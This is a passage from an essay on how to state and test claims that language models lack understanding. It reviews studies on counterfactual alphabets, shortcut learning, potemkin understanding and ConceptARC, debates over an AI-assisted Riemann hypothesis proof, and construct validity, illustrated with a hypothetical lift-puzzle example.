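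Critics shuffled the alphabet because its usual order appears all over the internet. *Response* (2023) tested people and GPT-3 on a fictional alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n. In this order, b f z t should change to b f z n, replacing the last letter with the next one. Some problems used letters two places apart, such as x l w f. In a larger study, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell moved between 2 and 20 letters or replaced the letters with symbols. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse with the altered alphabets, while people did about as well as before, according to the summary in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026). Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability was less general than people's.

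*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) also tested whether the models could follow the new alphabets at all, by asking which letter comes just after or just before a given one. It reports that the models usually answered correctly. This strengthens the critics' case because it rules out the simplest alternative explanation for the failures, that the models hadn't grasped the new order.

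Webb and colleagues attributed the failure to weakness in a separate skill, counting. To move two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to find a letter's position and count from there, and language models were known to be bad at counting. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 reached roughly human level on these problems when it could run code to count, and did significantly worse when it couldn't.

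This is a good test of another possible cause of the failures, but the code might have solved part of the analogy as well as doing the counting. Printing each letter's position in the prompt, with x as 1 and y as 2, would supply only the counting. Difficulty with counting is also a less convincing explanation for failures on problems that use only neighbouring letters, since the models had passed the check on those.

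Long and colleagues tested five recent models on 1,200 of these problems each, using one shuffled alphabet. The human score comes from Webb's group.

| Solver | Neighbouring letters | Letters two apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |
| People | – | 51.5% |

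The claim that language models can't do these problems is therefore false for GPT-5.4, at least for this alphabet. Webb's problems are public, so the model may have trained on similar ones. Its score also depends on its reasoning effort. At the low setting, it got 89.33% of the problems with neighbouring letters right.

People got only about half of the harder problems right, but we don't usually take their mistakes as evidence that they don't understand what an analogy is. They probably lost their place or ran out of patience. Anyone who attributes GLM-5.3's score of 29.5% to a lack of understanding needs a reason to interpret the model's mistakes differently.

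The pattern of errors can strengthen or weaken the case that a model failed because it lacks understanding. When the letters were two apart, Qwen got 3% right on problems that asked it to repair a faulty sequence, but averaged about 75% on the other five types. If it had no grasp of the alphabet's order, it should have done badly on nearly all of them. Something specific to repairing sequences seems to have gone wrong, though Long and colleagues don't know what.

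### Predictions from the training task

The competing explanations all predict that the model will fail, but they differ on which questions it will fail and what will make the failures stop. The claim that a model fails because it lacks understanding can therefore be tested only if it predicts a pattern that the other explanations don't.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) derives such a pattern from the way models learn. A system trained to predict text becomes good at producing probable text, so the paper predicts that it will do better when the task is common in its training data and when the right answer is a likely string of words. The paper expects this even for tasks with a fixed rule, where neither factor should matter.

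Shift ciphers are a good example. Encoding replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and decoding reverses this. A shift of 13, called rot-13, is common online because people use it to hide spoilers and the answers to riddles. GPT-4 did much better with rot-13 than with a shift of 2, which is rare. It also decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one.

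Output limits and poor counting don't predict this result. An output limit affects likely and unlikely sentences of the same length equally. Poor counting should make a shift of 13 harder than a shift of 2, but the opposite happened. Tokenization is a more plausible cause, because models often receive unusual words in more pieces, so a careful comparison has to use answers with similar numbers of tokens.

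The prediction has turned out to be partly false for later models. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It did far better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning text, when the task or the answer was probable. Training for reasoning had weakened the pattern without removing it. More recently, GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores with a shuffled alphabet suggest that the best models now have much less trouble with unfamiliar versions of a task.

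McCoy and colleagues attributed models' failures to the training task and weren't trying to show that models understand nothing. They wrote that once we see models as next-word predictors, it becomes remarkable that they can decode rot-13 at all. A critic could still use their method by defining understanding a rule as applying it equally well whatever the content. By that standard, GPT-4 didn't understand shift ciphers, but a model would if its accuracy didn't depend on how likely the answer was. The critic should give the same test to people, who also guess at likely words when they read bad handwriting.

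### A pattern for the lift puzzles

Ruth can do the same for her lift puzzles without looking inside the model. Suppose she says the model fails because it doesn't grasp that people stay in a lift until they get out. If she is right, it should lose track of passengers the story hasn't mentioned for a while, whether the puzzle has three events or thirty. It should make the same mistake about buses and waiting rooms. Adding a sentence that states the rule should correct most of its answers.

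If the model instead makes a random slip on 2% of events, it will get about 94% of three-event puzzles right and 55% of thirty-event ones. The slips will affect recently mentioned passengers as often as those not mentioned for a while, and stating the rule will make little difference. If Ruth finds this second pattern, her explanation for the failure was wrong, even though she correctly predicted that the model would fail.

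## What a model's success shows

An exam result is weaker evidence about a model than about a person, because of what examiners already know about people. So it isn't a double standard to ask whether a model that solves Ruth's twenty lift puzzles knows what a lift is, even though nobody asks this about a person who solves them.

### What examiners take for granted

A medical exam might have 200 questions, and examiners conclude from the answers that a candidate can deal with thousands of cases. They know that every candidate can follow a conversation and remember what a patient said five minutes ago, so they don't test this. They also know that hardly anyone can memorise ten thousand past questions. They can't assume any of this about a language model. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* says that when a model scores well, "it is not clear at all what has been measured".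 The article adds that exams are imperfect for people too, since they favour those who are good at exams.

The most obvious worry is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. Developers train models on much of the web, where people post past exam papers and discuss the answers. To check for contamination, researchers can write new questions, compare scores on questions published before and after the developer collected the data, or alter a well-known question so that the memorised answer is wrong. But a model can get even new questions right by using a shortcut.

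The classic example of succeeding by a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who answered sums by tapping his hoof. Experts who investigated him found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans nearly always got them wrong. Questioners had been unknowingly making tiny movements when the taps reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop when he saw them. He could therefore answer sums he had never met without memorising the answers or doing any arithmetic.

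In 2019, Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen named a test for language models HANS, after the horse Clever Hans. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. BERT did well on the standard test, but the researchers suspected that it mostly checked whether the two sentences used the same words. They wrote pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT usually answered that the second sentence followed, so it did much worse than guessing. When the researchers added similar pairs to the training data, its answers improved a great deal. The shortcut had been enough to do well on the original training data.

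### Dennett's quick probe

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained in a 1985 essay why people trust short tests. He proposed to call a city great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. A city that has all of these will almost certainly have thousands of other things the visitor didn't check, so the test works even though the things on the list don't make a city great. Dennett defended the Turing test in the same way. He thought nothing could carry on an unrestricted conversation unless it could also do any number of other intelligent things.

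He also described how the probe could fail. A small town that knew the criteria could pass without being a great city by hiring some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. A developer who trains a model on thousands of puzzles like those in a published test does something similar, even if nobody intends to cheat.

Dennett's argument therefore depends on what else could pass the test. Teachers have centuries of experience with how students go wrong on exams, but researchers have had only a few years to learn how language models go wrong.

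### Keystones and potemkins

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) express this dependence mathematically. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible examples of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have, including the mistaken ones, and Fₗ is the set that language models might have.

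A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that anyone whose interpretation is in Fₕ and agrees with f\* on all of S must have the correct interpretation. A good exam contains a keystone. If a model agrees with f\* on a keystone but has some other interpretation, its understanding is "potemkin", after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Each string the model gets wrong is also called a potemkin.

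Suppose that a haiku is any poem with three lines of five, seven and five syllables, and that people make only two mistakes about this. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem counts. An examiner shows a 5-8-5 poem and asks whether it is a haiku.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | 5-8-5 poem about a bus | 4-4-4 poem about a frog |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 5-7-5 | no | no |
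| Human mistake: 5-8-5 | yes | no |
| Human mistake: any three lines | yes | yes |
| Model's mistake: any three lines about nature | no | yes |

This single question is a keystone for people, because only a person with the correct interpretation will say no. The model also says no, but its reason is that buses aren't part of nature. It therefore passes the exam but will still accept the poem about a frog.

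Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are a valid test of models if Fₗ = Fₕ, which means that models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. This condition is stricter than necessary. The test would still work if models had misunderstandings of their own, as long as each one led to a wrong answer on the test. But an examiner who doesn't know what those misunderstandings are can't tell whether each one does.

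The framework doesn't distinguish competence from performance. Someone who knows exactly what a haiku is may still miscount the syllables in a long word. Their f would then differ from f\*, so by the definition above, the slip would count as a misunderstanding.

### How often models failed to use what they could define

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For each concept a model had defined correctly, they then asked it to classify examples, generate one that met certain constraints, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem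 with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

The potemkin rate is the share of these later questions that a model got wrong, except that the researchers doubled it for classification so that 1 would mean guessing between yes and no. The rate for classifying was 0.55, which means the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. The rate was 0.40 for both generating and editing, which means the models failed 40% of those tasks.

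The study's main weakness is that the researchers didn't give the same tasks to people. The framework assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, but many students memorize definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition isn't a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, and give examples. Some are convincing, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the point.

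The results by subject suggest that some tasks were hard or unclear. Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory but only 18% of those about psychological biases. In game theory, a model might have to write a three-by-three table of payoffs, with no number repeated, that has exactly the requested number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses). A person who understood Pareto optimality might also need several attempts.

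For psychological biases, the examples to classify were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists voted on which biases each post showed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with them about 31% of the time. Yet when it wrote its own examples of biases, or edited a post to add or remove a bias, the psychologists accepted everything it wrote. It is hard to see how a model that doesn't grasp these biases could do that. A simpler explanation for the disagreements is that the posts were often open to more than one reading.

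A single correct definition may also be too little evidence of understanding. When the researchers required some correct classifications as well, this helped only a little. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right about 35% of the time.

In a separate experiment, models produced examples and then judged them. A model that writes a slant rhyme and later says it isn't one can't have a stable but mistaken idea of slant rhymes. Without the doubling applied to the scores, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while the small reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. On another self-grading test, with questions from a general-knowledge exam, o3-mini's judgments were wrong or inconsistent about 33% of the time and GPT-4o's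 23%. The two models' ranking reversed between the tests, so it is doubtful that both tests measure one underlying lack of understanding.

### Newer models

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, extended the self-checking tests to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers it. After correction for guessing, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 for agreement with itself, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which was not distinguishable from chance given the small sample.

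The researchers then compared each model's consistency with how many of a set of doctor-confirmed medical mistakes it repeated. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in medical knowledge. The finding is tentative because it rests on only ten models, and it disappeared when they compared concepts within a single model. But it is a reason not to treat consistency as a sign of understanding, since a model could consistently apply a wrong definition, such as that a haiku is any three lines about nature.

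*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the potemkin idea to the 400 public training puzzles from the first version of ARC, Chollet's test with coloured grids. Besides producing the answer grid, models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid for 84% to 89% of the puzzles. Gemini passed all five other tests on 58% of them, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five on more than 8%.

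Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 87% of the time, independently, would pass all five only half the time. The researchers therefore took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and asked it five more questions, either of five different kinds or all of one kind. At least one failure appeared in 25.5% of trials with different kinds of question and in 20.2% of trials with a single kind. Most of these failures would have appeared even if the kind of question had stayed the same, so they look more like unreliability than like a gap between stating a rule and using it.

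The paper also reports that models "frequently contradict their own formalized rule". When a model's program was correct but its answer to another question was wrong, the program agreed with the answer only 21% of the time. But a correct program will nearly always reject a wrong answer, so this figure was almost certain to be low. The models also answered each question in a new session, with no record of their program. They had to work out the rule again each time, whereas a person would remember it.

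Most of the models ran at low reasoning settings, and there was no formal study of people. Two or three team members tried each new puzzle, and the team kept it if at least one of them produced the answer grid. Nobody knows how often people would pass all five of the other tests.

The gap between knowing something and using it also depends on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested models on questions about what characters in a story know or believe, and on questions that require using this information. On one test, a Llama model got 99.4% of the first kind right and 27.5% of the second. On another test, the largest gap for any model was 8.5 percentage points. The researchers also recovered some of the lost accuracy, which suggests that models sometimes failed because they didn't use an ability they had.

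### Right answers from the wrong rule

A potemkin is a wrong answer that follows a right one, but researchers can also examine the right answers themselves. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 puzzles called ConceptARC. These look like ARC puzzles, but each is about a simple idea such as "inside and outside". The researchers asked the models for the rule behind each puzzle as well as the answer grid. The models received each grid as a table of numbers that stood for colours.

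In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, put them in order and take the second smallest. This happened to fit all the examples and gave the right answer, but it treated the numbers as quantities when they were only codes for colours. About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. By accuracy alone, o3 would have looked slightly better than people, at 75.6% against 73%.

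The comparison with people is less secure than these figures suggest. For about 19% of people's correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. People also saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have used number codes as a shortcut. And Claude's rule is true of the examples, and anyone given a table of numbers might reasonably wonder whether their size matters.

But the study does show that a correct grid is poor evidence that a model used the idea the designers had in mind. The score also understated what o3 had worked out when it saw the puzzles as pictures. It stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but got only 29% of the grids right.

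Asking the same question in several forms makes shortcuts less likely to succeed. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the openly available models they tested got 63% of the grids right on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. But if the best model's correct answers had been spread randomly across the puzzles, it would have got all ten right on only about 1% of them. It seems to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and not for others, which a single test grid per puzzle would not have revealed.

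### Proofs that were in no training data

Contamination can't explain a correct answer to a problem nobody had solved before. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about distances between points that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line.

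Levent Alpöge and Claude produced about 17 million lines of Lean, and Mowshowitz reports that the Lean community verified the proof. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been working on a 940-page manuscript about the same problem. The idea seems unlikely to have leaked from there, because Mowshowitz describes Masullo's approach as distinct and Masullo himself said the manuscript was far from ready.

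Lean also rules out the kind of help Clever Hans had, since a proof can't pass its checks just by sounding plausible or because the examiner wants it to. The training data did contain a lot of relevant mathematics, but so does a mathematician's education.

The proof refutes any claim that language models can't contribute to a major new theorem. The theorem matters in itself, whatever else the model can do. Concluding that Claude understands number theory, though, means inferring many other abilities from this one success, as Dennett did about cities. A person who could contribute this much to such a proof could also handle thousands of easier problems, but whether the same is true of a model has to be checked.

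Small errors add up over 17 million lines, and Lean's error messages very likely helped Claude correct them. So the achievement belongs to Claude, Lean and Alpöge together, and people disagree on what it shows about Claude.

### Aaronson and the parrots

The title of computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a joke. "Stochastic parrot" suggests a system that repeats scraps of text, which is a strange description of something that has helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. Some readers missed the joke and complained that he was demeaning the models, so he added a note. He expected the proof to stand, partly because nobody had yet had to withdraw an AI result that came with a Lean proof, while several without one had been withdrawn.

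If someone found the main ideas already written down in an overlooked paper, the joke would lose much of its force. Another test would be to remove one of the assumptions the proof relies on and ask Claude which step now fails. Someone who understands a proof can do this easily, at least for its main steps, and the answer isn't in the original text. If Claude usually couldn't find the broken step in its own proofs, that would suggest it had found them by searching, without much grasp of why they work.

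### Marcus and the human guide

Marcus describes months of collaboration driven by Alpöge, "a brilliant mathematician with brilliant instincts", and says that as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done the work alone. This raises the Clever Hans question of how much the success depended on human cues. Alpöge didn't know the proof, so he couldn't have given it away, but he may have known which approaches were worth pursuing.

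Marcus's claim would be false if a model proved something comparable from a single prompt, with no mathematician steering it. There is already some evidence of this kind. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that bound to 67.2%. According to Scientific American, the people involved did little more than encourage it to "keep going". Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches.

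That result shows that human direction isn't always necessary for new mathematics. The unit distance problem, which OpenAI's model solved in one attempt, is further evidence. But the result is weaker than the hypothesis, and it doesn't refute what Marcus says about November. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line wouldn't have proved the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros, and exceptions could exist while making up 0% of them.

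Marcus also argues that mathematics suits these systems because a computer can check the answers. A proof found without any guidance is compatible with that argument. Equally striking work in a field without automatic checks would count against it. An example would be a historical argument that specialists accept as new and that later documents confirm.

### Kambhampati and approximate retrieval

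Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group devised the planning puzzles with disguised words, has a working hypothesis that reasoning models succeed through "approximate retrieval". Quanta Magazine describes this as somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this account, a model has absorbed a huge number of examples of what the steps in an argument look like. It combines similar steps into a plausible result, and a check then determines whether the result is right. This would explain why models have improved so much at mathematics and programming.

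He proposed this before the Riemann proof, and the proof is compatible with it. A system that proposes many plausible steps and keeps the ones Lean accepts could in principle make a lot of progress. The 650 failed ideas in August also fit it, although mathematicians, too, try many ideas that fail.

The hypothesis makes two testable predictions. The first is that if a model's success depends heavily on checking, the model should do far worse without a checker. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the unit distance proof came from the model's own reasoning, without the proof checker Lean. One success is weak evidence because it leaves out the failed attempts. The share of a model's first attempts at new problems that produce correct proofs without a checker would be much more informative.

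The other prediction is that success depends on having similar examples to retrieve. A developer could test this by removing one technique, and everything that uses it, from a model's mathematical training data, and then giving the model problems that require the technique. If the model reinvented it about as readily as it uses familiar techniques, retrieval would be a poor explanation. The experiment would be expensive with a large model, but a small one could provide a first test. Some such limit on what counts as "approximate" retrieval is needed, because otherwise any proof, including a person's, could be called a retrieval of its individual steps.

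Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of both Santa Fe studies, thinks the importance of how a model reaches its answers depends on what the model is used for. She compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which works although nobody knows exactly which statistical associations it relies on. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust a model when they can't check its answers.

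### De Toffoli and Duede on what a proof is for

Some critics object to the proof rather than the model. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians should be able to understand a proof, share it, and gain insight from it. One traditional advantage of a proof is that a mathematician can check it without trusting anyone else, but nobody can read 17 million lines of Lean. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

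If De Toffoli and Duede are proposing what the word "proof" should mean, no result could refute them, although mathematicians might choose not to use the word that way. Their complaint that AI proofs give people no insight can be tested, and a readable account that taught mathematicians something new would be evidence against it. Aaronson agrees that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, and he expects this to take years.

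An unreadable proof is also some evidence that the model lacks understanding, if understanding includes being able to explain an idea to someone else. It isn't strong evidence, because the argument may be very long, and the first proof of a difficult theorem is often ugly. After the August result, two mathematicians at Anthropic wrote a short note for experts that set out Claude's argument concisely. If people do the same for the Riemann proof, they will have answered De Toffoli and Duede, but they will have done the explaining themselves. A note would be better evidence of Claude's understanding if Claude wrote it and number theorists could use it to prove something else.

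## How to state the claim so that evidence could refute it

Many disputes about what a model's answers show would be shorter without the word "understanding", and some researchers prefer to avoid it. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, objected to programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" and is likely to mislead himself most of all. He advised calling it "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 does part of what understanding involves.

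McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics", and *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) extends the term to the names of tests. When programs scored higher than people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a headline announced that a Microsoft model had outperformed humans "in natural-language understanding". If the test had been called G0034, the headline would have reported only that a model scored higher on it than some people, typically online workers paid by the task.

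The warning also applies to failures. A critic who labels a group of mistakes "lack of understanding" hasn't explained them. Mitchell comes close to this in the same paper when she writes that it seems clear from their non-humanlike errors that the systems don't understand their data, at least in the human sense.

Following McDermott's advice, Ruth could say that her model loses track of passengers the story hasn't mentioned for several sentences. A developer could try to fix that, and a user would know what to watch for. Two people who disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness could still agree that the claim is true. The narrower wording also discourages readers from assuming too much. Freiesleben notes that people read a word like "reasoning" as if it described a person, and so expect related abilities that nobody has tested.

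### Understanding as a useful description

In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) make a less drastic proposal, which is to keep the word "understanding" but set a less demanding standard for using it. They complain that critics who deny models "real" understanding seldom say what that is, and often just cite Searle's room. On their account, we can't observe other people's mental states either, but we attribute them because doing so is useful. Someone who sees a person running towards a bus stop can suppose that the runner wants to catch the bus, and predict that they will wave to the driver, without knowing anything about their brain. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Taking this stance towards a language model makes sense if it helps people predict the model's answers, explain its errors or word their requests. It makes less sense for landing a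 Mars rover, because physics is a better guide.

This suggests a test, though van Dijk and colleagues don't propose one. Ruth could predict the model's answers to fifty new puzzles twice, first assuming that it understands lifts, then assuming that it leaves out any name just before "gets out". If the first set of predictions is more accurate, she should stop saying that the model doesn't understand.

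On this account, however, Block's lookup table would count as understanding, because people could predict its replies very well by treating it as an intelligent person. The account also gives little support to Ruth's "because". If saying that a model understands is only using a description that predicts its behaviour, then saying that it doesn't understand only reports that the description predicts badly, without identifying anything that made the model fail. Van Dijk and colleagues accept that scientists may want more than everyday usefulness, such as a description that fits with other accepted theories and covers many cases. They also don't object to looking for what underlies the behaviour.

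### What narrower claims leave out

People who ask whether a model understands something usually care about cases that nobody has tried yet. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how it does on any particular test, because that ability determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. Replacing "does it understand?" with a list of test results may therefore leave out the question that made the results interesting.

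Narrow claims can miss a difference like the one between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the two programs that predict how far an object falls. Only EQUATION can handle a time missing from the table, and the programs' test scores don't reveal this. A defender of narrow claims can always add another claim about such times, but the idea of adding it came from thinking about how the programs work, and no list of results would have suggested it.

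A claimant can keep the broad word "understanding" and still commit to what it implies. Chen and colleagues recommend first saying whether understanding is a matter of what a system has inside, what it can do, or both, and whether it also requires a certain history or conscious experience. The claimant should then check that the evidence is of the right kind and covers as much as the claim does. For example, if the claimant thinks understanding consists in having an internal model, a test score is only indirect evidence.

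### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced this problem with words such as "anxiety" and "intelligence", which refer to things nobody can observe directly. They call such things constructs, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is meant to measure. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed defining a construct by its place in a "nomological network", a set of predicted relations between constructs and things researchers can measure. Researchers check a test by seeing whether its scores relate to other scores as the network predicts.

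Freiesleben recommends this approach for language models and divides it into four steps. Researchers first specify the network. For reasoning, he would start from a well-supported theory of human abilities, in which reasoning includes narrower tasks such as solving syllogisms and continuing sequences like 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. People who reason well should also tend to have good working memory, but should be no better or worse than others in emotional intelligence.

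Next, researchers write a test for each task. They check that the questions represent the task fairly, that two separate tests of the same task give similar results, and that the scores predict the practical outcomes people want to use them to forecast. Third, they combine the task scores into a score for reasoning, calculate it for many models, and compare it with the models' scores for other abilities. If the relations between the scores differ from those in the network, they finally decide whether to change the tests or the network. Changing the network changes what "reasoning" means, so researchers should say when they do it.

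Ruth could draw a small network for lifts. She might predict that models that do well on lift puzzles will also do well on puzzles about buses and waiting rooms, and that their lift scores will have little to do with how well they spell. Her claim could then fail in several ways. If lift scores correlated with spelling scores but not with bus scores, she would have good reason to doubt that her puzzles measured a grasp of lifts, even if the model she was criticising did as badly as she expected.

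Model size complicates this because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. This means scores for lifts and buses may rise together across models even if the two kinds of puzzle have nothing else in common, and lift scores may rise with spelling scores even when both tests are good. Kearns found that when researchers apply to language models the statistical methods psychologists use for people, the main "ability" they extract often reflects little more than size. Kearns's own method, which estimates the effect of size separately, fitted the results on a public leaderboard better than the psychologists' method did. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis better than a method based on size and performance alone. Ruth should therefore compare models of similar size, or adjust for size, before she counts a correlation as support for her network.

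The approach also leaves out the causal claim. The psychologist Denny Borsboom argued that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores; "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben thinks this requirement is too strict for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for one to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. He defends correlations as something we should expect to see if there is such a cause. That is reasonable for comparing models, but anyone who says that a model fails *because* it lacks understanding has already claimed a cause, so it is fair to hold them to Borsboom's requirement. They could meet it by changing a model's internal record and seeing whether its answers change.

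In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) therefore wants research on models to meet one standard for what a score means and another for what caused it. Both require stable scores. In one study of moral dilemmas, many of the models' preferences reversed when researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Lin points out that an unreliable measure limits what any later study can find. If a test has a reliability of 0.40, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable scores, its correlation with anything else can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. So before Ruth interprets her model's score, she should reword some of the puzzles without changing their meaning and check whether the model gives the same answers.

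A shared vocabulary would help too. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail*, a report on a workshop about AI tests, says the participants are developing an atlas of AI traits and terminology. It also says that our concept of human reasoning may not apply to machines at all.

### A form for the claim

Ruth originally claimed that a model can't solve lift puzzles because it doesn't understand what a lift is. The table gives a version of her claim that evidence could refute. All the details are invented. She now uses altered puzzles, such as one where somebody gets out and then gets back in, because she thinks the model will solve the ordinary ones by rules of thumb.

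| Part of the claim | Ruth's version |
|---|---|
| System and training | Model M, the version released on 1 December 2026, trained to predict text and then to reason on checked problems |
| Task | 120 new, altered lift puzzles of 5 to 12 events; the model names everyone in the lift at the end |
| Conditions and tools | No tools; written working allowed; standard settings; one attempt at each puzzle |
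| Pass mark | Two wrong answers or fewer is a pass; seven or more is a failure; three to six is undecided |
| Human baseline | 50 adults with pencil and paper got 1% of the answers wrong |
| Date | Test on 15 January 2027; the claim covers this version only |
| Necessity premise | A solver that doesn't keep track of who is in the lift will get about 10% wrong, and one that does will get about 1% wrong |
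| Rival causes | Unclear wording: the human scores. Output limit: no answer cut off. Leaked answers: unpublished puzzles. Sensitivity to wording: a reworded copy of each puzzle |
| Conclusion from a pass | Ruth accepts that Model M keeps track of passengers, and withdraws the claim that it doesn't understand lifts in this sense |

The exact version matters because companies update their models, sometimes without announcing it. Lin calls this version drift and warns that evidence about a model's reliability expires with each new version. If Ruth ran half her puzzles before an update and half after, she might mistake the effect of the update for the effect of her alterations. Someone can make a broader claim by changing the first and sixth rows, for example to cover any language model released before 2029.

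The conditions of a test can affect the result as much as the model does. In his earlier paper on misconceptions, Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional-resources group. A later trial used the same cases and scoring but had the doctor and the AI assess each case separately before the AI combined their views. Doctors in that trial scored 82–85%, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources. A critic who reported only the first trial could have blamed the model for a problem with how people were using it.

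People often guess the human baseline instead of measuring it. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models understand simple statements less well than people do, and argues that the original study overestimated people's performance and underestimated the models'. People and the weaker models both struggled particularly with questions that invited a reasonable inference beyond what the statement said. Lin gives an example of a more informative baseline, from a test on scientific papers. An AI system that searches the literature reached 85.2% precision, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. Because these conditions are stated, anyone who thinks the comparison is unfair can say which one they would change.

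Ruth's necessity premise was originally that nothing can solve the puzzles without understanding lifts. She now claims only that a solver that doesn't keep track of the passengers will make more mistakes. She can get both error rates by experiment. The 1% comes from the adults. For the 10%, she could write a short program that applies the rules of thumb she suspects the model uses, and count how many of the 120 puzzles it gets wrong. This tests only the rules she has thought of, so a model with a better one might make fewer mistakes than her program without keeping track of the passengers.

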